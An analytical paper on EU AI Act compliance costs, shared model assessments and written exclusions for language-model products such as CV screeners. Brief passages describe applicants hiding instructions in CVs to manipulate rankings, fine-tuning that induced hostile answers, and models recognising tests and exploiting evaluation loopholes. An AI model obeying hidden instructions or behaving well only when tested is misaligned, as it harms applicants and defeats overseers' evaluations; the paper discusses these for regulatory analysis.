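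The European Commission still relies on its 2021 cost totals. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to amend the Act, gives a maximum of €100 million to €500 million a year for all providers of high-risk systems, plus about €100 million for verification. These amounts assume harmonised standards are available. Without them, the Commission expected costs to be 34% higher, based on a survey of companies that had signed the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early.

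That 34% looks too low given the survey's numbers. A fifth of the respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50% to 80%, about 27% expected 20% to 50%, and the remaining 40% gave no figure. With 80% for the top group and midpoints for the next two, the average is 34% only if respondents who gave no figure are counted as expecting no increase. Without them, the average is about 57%. However, companies that wanted a delay had little reason to guess low.

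### Two newer estimates

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, puts the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for each system that product-safety and quality-management rules already cover, and expects other systems to cost more. Mills attributes the range to the Commission but does not name the source document, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. If Mills is right, the range could apply to an AI system in a medical device, but it would be too low for most CV screeners.

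DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, gives a figure more than ten times as high. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, its director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), wrote that a company with 50 workers would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000 and then up to €150,000 a year. The low and high figures for the initial costs come from different studies. For the low figure, Bonefeld-Dahl cites the 2021 study, where the closest figure is the upper estimate for setting up a quality management system.

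For the upper end, Bonefeld-Dahl cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association, which put certification at over €200,000, personnel at €100,000 and a year's operation at €300,000. These add up to €600,000, so the "initial" cost appears to include a yearly one, and the €150,000 a year is then added to that. The €600,000 also includes certification, which a company using internal control doesn't need.

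The article was part of DIGITALEUROPE's campaign to move machinery, medical devices and radio equipment to a section of Annex I where the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) lists the certification industry among the opponents of the change. That industry also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells assessments. In May 2026 lawmakers agreed to keep medical devices within the full scope of the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

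| Estimate | For what? | What does it include? |
|---|---|---|
| €6,000–€7,000 (Commission, 2021) | One system | Meeting the requirements; verification is extra |
| About €29,000 (Renda and colleagues' 17%) | One system worth €170,000 | All five requirements, for a company starting from nothing |
| €193,000–€330,000, then €71,400 a year (CEPS) | One company | A new quality management system |
| €23,850–€40,400 (Mills, attributed to the Commission) | One system | Extra cost where product-safety and quality rules already apply |
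| €320,000–€600,000, then up to €150,000 a year (Bonefeld-Dahl) | A company of 50 people | Start-up costs, apparently with certification and a year's operation at the upper end |

### What a company pays once and what it pays again

A company pays most of the cost of a quality management system once, however many products it sells. On the 2021 figures, a company with thirty screeners would pay about €6,400 to €11,000 per product, while a start-up with one product would have to recover the whole amount from that product. Small companies may now use a simplified system, so these figures are probably too high for some of them.

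Other costs, such as risk analysis and test data, recur with each use. The European Commission estimated that documentation and information for users would cost about €8,000 per system, and that simpler paperwork would save companies slightly above the SME limit a quarter of that. The 2026 amendments simplified documentation for these companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Entering a system in the EU database takes no more than two and a half hours' work, or about €100.

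Some of the costs that recur with each downstream use are for testing the underlying model. Companies can reduce only these costs by sharing evidence about the model.

### A simple cost model

Suppose *N* companies each build one high-risk system on the same language model. Each assessment has a part that concerns the model, costing *m*, and a part that concerns the application, costing *a*. Each company repeats the whole assessment *r* times a year. If every company works separately, the total for the first year is

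*N*(*m* + *a*)(1 + *r*).

If the companies share one assessment of the model but each still assesses its own application, the total is

(*m* + *Na*)(1 + *r*).

Assessing 300 systems separately costs €18.0 million if the model part costs €10,000 per system, the application part costs €20,000, and each system is reassessed once a year. Sharing the model part reduces the total to €12.02 million. These inputs are illustrative. The €30,000 for a full assessment is close to the 2021 study's €29,000, but the split between model and application is a guess. The table varies the inputs and keeps the rest of the example the same.

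| Change to the example | Separate (€ million) | Shared model part (€ million) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 12.02 | 33% |
| 10 systems instead of 300 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Four reassessments a year | 45.0 | 30.05 | 33% |
| Model part €20,000, application part €10,000 | 18.0 | 6.04 | 66% |
| Model part €2,000, application part €28,000 | 18.0 | 16.80 | 7% |
| Each reassessment costs a fifth of the first assessment | 10.8 | 7.21 | 33% |

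The percentage saved depends almost entirely on how much of an assessment concerns the model. With more than a few systems, the saving is close to *m*/(*m* + *a*), however many reassessments there are. If most of the work is collecting realistic CVs and trying out the controls with recruiters, sharing evidence about the model will save little.

Making reassessments cheaper could save more than sharing the model part does. If each reassessment cost a fifth as much as the first assessment, the total for separate assessments would fall by €7.2 million, compared with €5.98 million from sharing. A maker that keeps its test CVs and can rerun them automatically on a new version would get some of this saving without the developer's help.

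The formula for sharing understates the cost, because a downstream company has to check that the developer's evidence applies to its product. If each check costs €3,000, the total rises from €12.02 million to €13.82 million, and at €10,000 the saving disappears. The developer's assessment would probably also cost more than €10,000, since it would have to serve customers with different needs. However, the developer could spend up to €3 million on each round with 300 customers, or €100,000 with ten, before sharing became more expensive than working separately.

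The number of systems to assess is also uncertain. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a large automotive company whose employees generate 300 new apps every week on an internal AI platform. These apps are very unlikely to count as new generative AI models that each need their own documentation, as Bonefeld-Dahl warns they could, because building an app on a model does not create a new model. Even a company that retrains a model normally becomes its provider only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power, according to guidance from the European Commission. Most office apps aren't high-risk either, but if six of the 300 evaluated employees' performance, the company would have six high-risk systems to assess from a single week.

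The cost model also leaves out fixed costs. If each of the 300 systems came from a different company with no quality management system, setting one up at every company would cost between €57.9 million and €99 million in total on the 2021 figures, several times the €18 million for the assessments. Sharing evidence about the AI model would not reduce this amount. If ten companies made thirty systems each, the set-up cost would be €1.9 million to €3.3 million. For a start-up with a single product, repeated testing of the AI model may therefore be a fairly small part of the total cost.

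### If the developer assessed the uses as well

The saving would be far larger if the developer could assess the applications too. Suppose the 300 products serve only 25 different uses, and the developer assesses the model and all 25 uses before release. If nobody had to repeat these assessments, the total would be (€10,000 + 25 × €20,000) × 2, or €1.02 million.

That figure depends on whether the developer's test of "ranking job applicants" carries over to a finished screener with its own instructions, customers and CVs. If it carried over for half the products and the other 150 companies still had to assess their applications, the total would be €7.02 million. If it carried over for none, the total would be €13.02 million, which is €1 million more than sharing the model part alone. On these inputs, assessing 25 uses in advance saves money once it replaces more than 25 of the 300 application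 parts. That threshold is low, but a company that uses the developer's results as a starting point and then tests its own product saves only some of the cost of its application part.

### When a model update requires a new assessment

The number of reassessments depends largely on how often the developer changes the model, but a new version requires reassessment only if it counts as a substantial modification of the product built on it. An update that only produces the same scores faster probably doesn't count, while one that gives lower scores to job applicants with career breaks probably does, unless that change was planned for in the original assessment.

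For the duties of model developers, the European Commission treats all versions that one developer derives from the same large pre-training run as a single model, even if the developer markets one of them as new. But the test for a substantial modification applies to the finished system, so a new version may legally count as the same model while the screener built on it needs a new assessment.

In 2022, when EU lawmakers were considering conformity assessments for general-purpose systems, OpenAI objected that having to repeat the assessment after changes could delay updates that make a system safer. The definition of a substantial modification gives this argument some support, because it covers changes that affect compliance, including improvements. Suppose a developer discovers that applicants can move to the top of the ranking by hiding an instruction in their CVs, and trains the model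 to ignore such instructions. If the fix had to wait for an outside assessor, applicants could keep using the trick until the assessment was done.

The final Act avoids much of this delay. The model itself needs no conformity assessment, so the developer can release the fix at once. Most companies that build on the model use internal control, so they wait only for their own tests. Those tests are worth running, because a change that stops the model from obeying hidden instructions might also change how it reads an honest but oddly formatted CV.

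To use the exemption for planned changes, a provider can describe in the technical file which changes it expects and how it will keep the system compliant when they happen. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 expressly states that changes planned in this way are not substantial modifications. The maker of a CV screener could commit itself to the following steps for each new version of the model:

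1. Run the original test CVs, including the career-break pairs and the hidden instructions, on the finished product.
2. Compare the results with limits that it fixed in the first assessment.
3. Switch to the new version only if every result is within those limits, and record the results in the technical file.
4. Otherwise keep the old version, or turn off the ranking if the old version is unsafe.

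It is unclear whether an authority would accept a plan covering any future version that passes the tests. A plan limited to security fixes and minor updates from the same developer seems safer, because the maker can describe those changes fairly precisely. Even when no new assessment is needed, the maker has to pay for the tests, though this may be much closer to a fifth of the original cost than to the full amount.

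### Waiting for a notified body

Biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices may need an outside assessor, and their makers may have to wait for one. Nobody knows how long the wait will be, because the duties do not yet apply. When the European Commission proposed the 2026 amendments, it warned that delays in designating assessment bodies could significantly increase costs, and that too few notified bodies might be available when the rules began to apply. To reduce the risk of a shortage, it proposed a simpler application procedure and a transitional rule.

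The EU has already had this problem with medical devices. It adopted stricter rules for them in 2017, and by October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications but issued only 1,990 certificates. The EU has since extended the transition to December 2027 for high-risk devices and December 2028 for medium-risk ones, partly to avoid shortages. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* of December 2025 reports capacity bottlenecks, longer certification times and high costs for small companies under the new rules. Small and medium-sized companies make up 90% of the more than 38,000 medical device manufacturers.

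Some of the delay came from repeated checks. Certificates had to be renewed at fixed intervals regardless of the device's record, and the renewals kept notified bodies from dealing with new products. Notified bodies also had no agreed criteria for which changes to a device were "substantial". The same uncertainty would cause more trouble for products built on language models, because the models change more often than most devices.

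If all 300 products in the example needed an outside assessment and one reassessment, notified bodies would have 600 files to examine in the first year, compared with two if they examined only the model. But a delay to either of those two files could hold up all 300 products, which is a serious drawback when the new version contains a security fix. An outside check of the model would therefore need an exception allowing urgent fixes to be released before they are examined.

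### Who pays

With separate assessments, each of the 300 companies in the example pays €60,000 in the first year. If the developer pays for the model part of the assessment once, each company pays €40,000 and the developer pays €20,000, which it could recover by charging each customer about €67. A developer with few competitors could instead charge each customer €20,000 for the evidence. The total cost of the assessments would still fall by €5.98 million, but the developer would keep the entire saving.

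Assessing 25 uses in advance would cost the developer €1.02 million in the first year, whether or not anyone bought a product for each use. A large developer could easily afford that. A small one might exclude the uses instead, or pay to assess a few and leave its customers to assess the others.

Updates are a particular problem because the developer chooses when to make them and its customers bear most of the cost. In the shared version of the example, a reassessment costs the developer €10,000 and its customers €6 million in total. The developer therefore has little financial reason to make fewer updates or to report exactly what has changed. Contracts could help by requiring the developer to rerun its published tests on each new version.

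According to analysis for the UK government, adding up compliance costs, as the 2021 study did, does not show how much companies pass on to consumers or whether small firms carry a disproportionate burden. An established software company could spread the €330,000 for a quality management system over a thousand customers, at €330 each. A start-up with ten customers would have to charge each of them €33,000 or find investors to cover the loss.

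None of these estimates include the harm that separate assessments can cause job applicants. If a company saves €20,000 on an assessment by leaving out a test for career breaks, applicants may lose interviews because of a fault that the test would have found.

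## Whether uses can be foreseen and tested before release

The savings from assessing uses in advance depend on two assumptions: that a developer can list the uses, and that its test results still hold once another company has built a product on the model. Sceptics tend to run together three objections that each need their own evidence: there are too many uses to list, nobody can foresee some of them, and testing a model does not show how it will perform in a given use. The objection about test results is the most serious, and the one about the number of uses is the weakest.

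### Counting the high-risk uses

The obvious reply to Hacker, Engel and Mauer's objection about the number of high-risk uses is that the Act contains a list. Annex III covers eight areas, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and the version adopted in 2024 names 25 uses within them:

| Area | Uses | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | 3 | Remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits, emotion recognition |
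| Critical infrastructure | 1 | Safety components in, for example, road traffic or water supply |
| Education | 4 | Admissions, marking, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating in exams |
| Employment | 2 | Recruitment; managing staff, including promotion and dismissal |
| Essential services | 4 | Public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | 5 | Risk of becoming a victim, lie detectors, reliability of evidence, risk of offending, profiling |
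| Migration | 4 | Lie detectors, risk assessment, asylum and visa applications, identifying people |
| Justice and elections | 2 | Helping courts to research and apply the law; influencing votes |

The developer of a text-only model can exclude at least the three biometric uses, which leaves 22 headings for a declaration. The list omits high-risk AI in regulated products. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) gives cars, toys and aviation as examples. But a company that puts a language model into a toy at least knows which product the model will be used in.

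A single heading can cover several uses. The recruitment entry, for example, covers targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. A model may also perform one task, such as ranking applicants, well in one language or occupation and badly in another. The EU has 24 official languages, and the International Standard Classification of Occupations has ten major groups. If the developer releases four versions of its model a year, that makes 24 × 10 × 4 = 960 combinations of language, occupation and version for one task, without distinguishing large employers from small ones.

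These 960 combinations may not all need testing. If switching to Portuguese lowered accuracy by the same amount for every occupation and version, the developer could test one starting combination and then vary one factor at a time, which takes 1 + 23 + 9 + 3 = 36 tests. This shortcut fails if the factors interact, for instance if the model is accurate on Portuguese-language CVs from nurses but not from electricians.

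The effect of a prompt's language probably depends partly on the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that follows new government rules on AI, prompts in languages other than English were modestly harder for most models, though unevenly. Qwen3-235B, which its developer built for many languages, scored 0.07 lower on a scale where 1.00 is perfect, about the same drop as for smaller models built mainly for English.

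The legal list is short, but the list of conditions under it is very long. No single product needs to be tested under most of those conditions. A start-up that sells a CV screener to Portuguese hospitals has to test one language, a few occupations and the version it uses. It would make sense for the developer to write an entry under each heading, and for the start-up to test the conditions its own customers will create.

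### What people do with general-purpose systems

Annex III helps only with uses that lawmakers have thought of. For other uses, the best evidence is developers' records of how people use their products.

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. None of the researchers read the messages. Software removed personal details, and language models then sorted the messages into 24 categories, which the researchers grouped into seven topics. They checked the sorting against human judgements of a public set of conversations.

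Anthropic's researchers match conversations to the job tasks listed in O*NET, a US Department of Labor catalogue. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers November 2025. According to the news site iAfrica, it used 1 million conversations from the chat service Claude.ai and 1 million requests through the API, which lets other companies build the model into their products. Anthropic (2026) did the same with 1 million conversations from one week in February.

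| Study | Common uses | Rare uses |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Practical guidance, seeking information and writing: about 77% | Data analysis: 0.4%; games and role play: 0.4% |
| Appel and colleagues | Ten commonest tasks: 24% on Claude.ai, 32% on the API | About 3,000 other work tasks on Claude.ai |
| Anthropic, February data | Ten commonest tasks: 19% on Claude.ai | Almost no tasks that earlier samples had missed |

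Use is concentrated in a few tasks, but many others each occur rarely. The most common task in November 2025, fixing errors in software, accounted for 6% of Claude.ai conversations. The roughly 3,000 tasks outside the top ten averaged at most 0.025% each.

A small share of messages can still involve many people. Users with consumer accounts sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 0.4% is roughly ten million messages a day. If one message in a million asked ChatGPT to rank job applicants, it would receive about 2,600 such requests a day, but a sample of 1.1 million messages would have a one-in-three chance of containing none. Even if the sample included some, the published categories would not reveal them, because none of the 24 is about hiring. The requests would probably be counted as data analysis or summarising.

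The February sample is the best evidence on whether people keep inventing new uses. Almost every work task in it had already appeared in an earlier sample, which counts against the idea that users constantly do things nobody could have predicted. However, O*NET lists work that people did before they had AI, so a new use might be recorded under the nearest old task.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that people who had joined in the same period sent more messages over time. The researchers attributed this partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". A model's uses could therefore change after testing even if the developer doesn't change the model.

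One developer's usage records are also a poor guide to how people use another developer's models. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while computing and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. The companies measure use differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Both companies studied their own customers with their own software, and outsiders cannot repeat the work. The ChatGPT study also left out business, enterprise and education accounts, where most use for hiring and exam marking probably occurs, so nobody can work out the share of high-risk uses from these figures.

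### What a developer learns only after release

The share of use that goes to each kind of task changes, though the kinds themselves may be fairly stable. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT use to 24% in a year. Making and analysing images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7%, with a spike when new image tools arrived in April 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that after another image release a year later, the share reached 7.8% worldwide and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. It was easy to foresee that an image generator would lead people to make more images, but it would have been much harder to predict how many, or that the share would be higher in Brazil and Colombia.

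Two kinds of automated work, sales outreach and monitoring markets or proposing investments, at least doubled their share of use on Anthropic's API between November and February. Neither looks like an Annex III use, but automated screening of applicants, which is one, could grow just as fast, and a developer would notice only by checking its records.

A sample of usage also has to cover the right time of year. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling and found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in February would likewise reveal little about how schools use a model to mark summer exams.

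Developers never learn some facts about how their models perform in use. A developer might see from its records that someone pasted in fifty CVs, but not whether the applicant ranked last would have been good at the job. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer may have no records at all. The employer or the company that made the screening tool has to collect this information.

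Foreseeability is a matter of degree, and it improves with each release. Most tasks recur, so a developer's records from version 2.0 are a decent guide to how people will use version 2.1. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider misuse only if it is *reasonably* foreseeable, but a developer that has published a study of its users' habits would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen them. This favours a declaration that the developer updates after release over one that it tries to complete beforehand.

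### Why a good result may not carry over

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why knowing the use is not enough. They start with older AI systems trained for one task, such as credit scoring. An evaluator of such a system knows its purpose and which inputs it will receive, and a second evaluator can repeat the test.

A general-purpose language model has no specific use to test against, because its basic training consists of predicting missing words. Its inputs are almost unlimited, and its behaviour changes with the instructions a company writes for it and with fine-tuning (further training on the company's own examples). Developers therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that bear little resemblance to real work.

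Wang and colleagues argue that concrete harms appear only in the "combination" of model and application, which is the main argument for assessing each use downstream. They conclude that regulators should generally focus on uses and consequences. They also consider many uses "hard, if not impossible, to foresee", but the usage data only partly support this.

Their argument is conceptual, but several experiments in 2026 tested whether results carry over. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put questions from four benchmarks to six leading models. The questions concerned social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and also through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work:

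- ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and taking actions.
- The multi-agent scaffold has several instances of the model work on the answer.
- Map-reduce splits the question into pieces, sends them to separate instances and combines what comes back.

Across 60,112 scored answers, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores within two points of each other as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra failure in every 14 answers.

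On these averages, test results for the bare model predict results with two of the three scaffolds quite well. But a company buys one model, and individual models differed widely. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A fixed correction, such as subtracting seven points for map-reduce, would have been badly wrong for both.

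Gringras traced much of the map-reduce effect to missing answer options. When the program split up a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the options, so the separate instances were answering a different question. In a follow-up experiment with open-ended questions, each instance saw the whole question, and the models passed 837 times out of 1,100, compared with 843 when asked directly.

A CV screener could easily have the same fault. If it split each CV into sections and sent them to separate instances of the model, the instance that flagged a two-year gap might never receive the line about parental leave on the next page. The model developer's tests could not reveal this, but the screener's maker could find it in an afternoon by checking what text the model receives.

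Ordinary settings can also change the results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) describes an experiment that put 401 questions to one family of models through two means of access, with and without web search, three times each. Search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it reversed which means of access did better. Up to 21% of the questions got inconsistent answers when repeated. An employee who switches on web search may therefore be using a configuration that nobody has tested.

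A good score may come from filters around the model rather than from the model itself. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 in *AIR-BENCH Live*, entirely because filters on the API blocked the harmful prompts before they reached the models. A company that used either model through a service without those filters could not rely on the score.

Fine-tuning can do more damage than a missing filter. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. Few companies would train a product on such data, but a maker that fine-tunes its screener on past hiring decisions should not assume that the developer's safety results still apply.

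The product also affects how closely people supervise the model. Anthropic rated how much users left to the model's judgement on a scale from 1 to 5. When both used Sonnet models, the rating was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code, a programming tool, than in the company's chat and office products. Across all models, a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and office use, but one human prompt in Claude Code. Different people may choose different products, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that a developer cannot tell from the model alone how much checking people will do.

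### When the test changes and the model does not

Sometimes test results seem not to carry over to another setting only because they were measured differently. When Gringras changed questions from multiple-choice to open-ended, scores moved by about 5 to 20 points, depending on the benchmark. The two formats needed different scoring methods, so these shifts don't prove that the models became safer or less safe.

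Even rewording the marking instructions can change the result of a safety test. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one language model judged the answers of six others under 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that it classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the variation came from changes in wording that kept the meaning of the instructions the same.

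A start-up that gets a worse result than the developer published may just have marked the answers more strictly. It can't make a fair comparison from a declaration that gives only the percentage. It also needs the developer's questions and scoring instructions, and the name of any model that did the marking.

The choice of benchmark also explained 15.1% of the variation in Gringras's results, while the choice of scaffold explained 0.5%. "Safe" therefore means little unless the developer names the test. Gringras estimated the reliability of a single overall safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 0.88, so such a score could be worthless or quite good. Someone else also needs to repeat the experiment, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test.

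### What a test of the model can establish

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that produces benchmarks, acknowledged early that a test result for one use may not apply to another. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) presented 43,090 test prompts for one use, an adult chatting in English with a general assistant. They warned that a good result "does not automatically extend" to financial advice, education, therapy or customer service. Under their rules, a company that adds new standing instructions to a tested model must present the modified model as untested.

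That version was a trial. MLCommons released a full benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024, covering twelve categories of hazard, and later added other languages and attacks designed to get round a model's safeguards. These additions made the test of general chat more thorough, but it still did not test exam marking or CV ranking.

Vidgen and colleagues also pointed out that some answers are unacceptable in almost any product, such as justifying violence or helping someone find child abuse material. A test for such answers can serve as a minimum standard. Wang and colleagues also allow rules aimed at the model if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, rules about uses would be impractical, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Help with building biological weapons is a plausible candidate for such rules, since it would be reckless to wait to see which product someone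 misuses.

Tests of a model alone are best at showing that something can happen. If a tester gets a model to reveal one person's address from its training data, the model can leak personal data, and everyone who builds on it should know. A thousand attempts without a leak are much weaker evidence that the model won't leak data, because a different product may prompt it in ways the tester never tried.

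| Property | What a test of the model can establish | What depends on the product |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | That the model has it | Whether filters keep it from users |
| Leaking training data | That leaks are possible | Whether users can trigger them |
| Obeying hidden instructions | Which attacks work on the model | Whether outsiders' text reaches it, and what an attack could achieve |
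| Refusing requests that are unacceptable anywhere | A minimum standard for the tested version | Whether fine-tuning or new instructions have weakened it |
| Accuracy at a particular job | A rough comparison between models | How accurate the finished product is |
| Unequal treatment of groups | A warning sign | How large the difference is, and who loses by it |
| Human oversight | Almost nothing | Whether people notice and correct mistakes |

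Pre-release testing has become less reliable, even for the first few rows of the table. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a developer finds nothing, the model may be harmless, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. The maker of a CV screener has some advantage because it can test the finished product on past applications, with the applicants' permission, and these resemble real work much more than benchmark questions do.

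## When a written exclusion of high-risk uses counts

A provider that cannot or does not want to test every use of its product can forbid some uses instead. It can easily add "not for high-risk uses" to the terms of a chat assistant. If that phrase were enough to avoid the high-risk duties, few providers would carry out a conformity assessment for a general-purpose product. If it had no effect, a provider would be responsible for hiring decisions that customers made with its product against its terms. EU institutions have tried several rules between these extremes since 2022.

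### The Council's exemption and OpenAI's objection

The Council's 2022 draft of the AI Act would have applied the high-risk requirements to nearly every capable language model, but Article 4c exempted providers that had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in the instructions or accompanying information. Providers lost the exemption if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI quotes the 15 June 2022 version of the article in its white paper on the Act.

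OpenAI believed it qualified for the exemption. It would not support a product that used its model GPT-3 to determine job eligibility, though it might support one that drafted job advertisements for a person to review. Because customers reached GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, the company could review who signed up and stop repeated abuse. But running these controls meant thinking constantly about misuse, which gave OpenAI reasons to expect misuse. A competitor that never looked for misuse would have no such reasons and could keep its exemption. OpenAI warned that the rule might encourage providers "to turn a blind eye to potential risks".

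The strength of this objection depends on what "sufficient reasons" means. If it refers to what the provider actually knows, OpenAI was right that the rule rewards ignorance. If it refers to what any sensible provider ought to know, ignorance is no defence, but hardly any exclusion would succeed, because anyone selling a capable language model had reason to think that some customer would use it to rank CVs.

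OpenAI proposed replacing the misuse clause with a requirement that providers periodically assess how people might misuse the system and take reasonable measures against the risks. Providers would still have to exclude high-risk uses, but a provider that discovered misuse would keep its exemption as long as it responded.

That is a better incentive, but it is lenient toward providers. Nobody outside the company would check its assessments, and it is unclear whether any amount of continuing misuse would end the exemption. For example, a provider might find that 5,000 employers were using its assistant to rank applicants, and email each of them a reminder of the terms. If the reminder counted as a reasonable measure, the provider would stay exempt even if all 5,000 continued.

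The text the Council adopted in December 2022 kept the clause on expected misuse. It also required providers to make the exclusion in good faith and to take proportionate measures against any misuse they learned of. A provider that investigated misuse could still lose its exemption because of what it found.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Act Trilogues* (2023), written while the Council and the Parliament were negotiating the final text, opposed any such exemption. The institute did not want some of the world's largest companies to escape regulation by declaring that nobody should deploy their systems in high-risk settings. The negotiators dropped both the exemption and the duties it would have released providers from.

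### What an exclusion does under Article 25(2)

The final Act gives exclusions a much smaller role. Article 25(2) applies only once another company has become the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by turning a chat assistant into a CV screener. An exclusion then releases the original provider from its duty to help that company with the conformity assessment.

Article 25(2) does not determine whether the original system was high-risk, so a company cannot rely on it to show that its own assistant needs no assessment.

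The drafting is also awkward. The paragraph under which the original provider stops being the provider of the changed system also says "This paragraph shall not apply" where the original provider has excluded high-risk uses. On a literal reading, a company that forbade use in hiring would remain a provider of its customer's CV screener, though it would have been released if it had forbidden nothing. Lawmakers can hardly have wanted that result. The exclusion almost certainly lifts only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, since the rest of the sentence mentions only documentation and recital 86 of the Act connects the exclusion only with the duty to cooperate.

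A developer that excludes high-risk uses still has a separate duty under Article 53 to give information about its general-purpose model to companies that build on it. A start-up that builds a screener directly on the model can still ask for the model's documentation, even if the developer disapproves of the product.

### Paragraph 12, sentence by sentence

Whether the original assistant is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. In paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission explains how it would determine that purpose.

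The provider's description of the intended use matters for general-purpose AI systems and other systems with several purposes. This follows from the Act's definition of intended purpose.

Under the main rule, a system is high-risk if the provider's materials present it as "broadly applicable" to many kinds of task and setting, without consistently excluding high-risk uses or setting other limits. Its intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". A tool sold only for transcribing meetings does not become high-risk just because its maker did not mention hiring, and a broad assistant does not become high-risk if its maker has consistently excluded the high-risk uses.

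The Commission's list of relevant materials includes contracts, terms of service and usage policies, none of which appear in the Act's definition. This helps providers, who would normally put an exclusion in these documents.

If a written exclusion fails the test, a text-only assistant could have to meet the requirements for as many as 22 of the uses in Annex III, including some its maker has never considered, such as examining asylum applications (Smith, 2026, *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*). Excluding hiring alone would not be enough, because exam marking and the other uses would remain.

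Lawyers differ in how firmly they state the rule. DLA Piper considers it in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) says such a system's purpose "may potentially" include high-risk uses, but the Commission wrote "will".

The Commission adds that the rule applies "in particular" where high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. Most of the dispute is about this sentence. The words "in particular" suggest that the sentence illustrates the main rule, so capability alone should not make a system high-risk unless the provider has also failed to set limits. But it illustrates the rule poorly, because ranking CVs is feasible and foreseeable with almost any capable assistant.

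It is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 10, in which the Commission repeats that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, because it treats foreseeability as a reason to bring a use inside. The two paragraphs are compatible only if one looks at the provider's limits first. Ranking applicants with an assistant sold "for any task" is then an intended use, while doing so with an assistant whose provider has consistently ruled out hiring is misuse, however predictable it may be.

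Under the fourth sentence, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the way the provider presents the product, including its examples, in practice allows for or encourages those uses. A video of a manager dropping a folder of CVs into the assistant would probably defeat the exclusion, even if it never mentioned recruitment by name.

Finally, the Commission wants limits to be described "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. "Not for high-risk uses within the meaning of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689" is clear to a lawyer, but an office manager might not realise that it covers shortlisting bookkeepers. "Do not use this assistant to score, rank or reject job applicants" would be much better.

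Paragraph 12 concerns only what the provider writes or shows to customers. The Commission does not mention filters, refusals or monitoring. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that contractual exclusions without "coherent operational substance" will not protect providers. That is sensible advice, but it goes further than the Commission's wording.

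### Three sellers of one assistant

Suppose three companies sell the same chat assistant under their own brands. All three versions rank CVs equally well and differ only in the limits each company places on their use.

The silent seller advertises "one assistant for every task in your business" and excludes nothing. Under paragraph 12, its assistant is high-risk. Businesses shortlist job applicants, so "every task" includes hiring, even if the seller never had it in mind. The seller must either assess the high-risk uses it has not excluded or change its materials.

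If a seller forbids high-risk uses only in clause 14 of its terms of service, the exclusion fails when its website recommends the assistant to recruiters. Such conflicts may be common. DLA Piper observes that many providers explicitly promote their general-purpose products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

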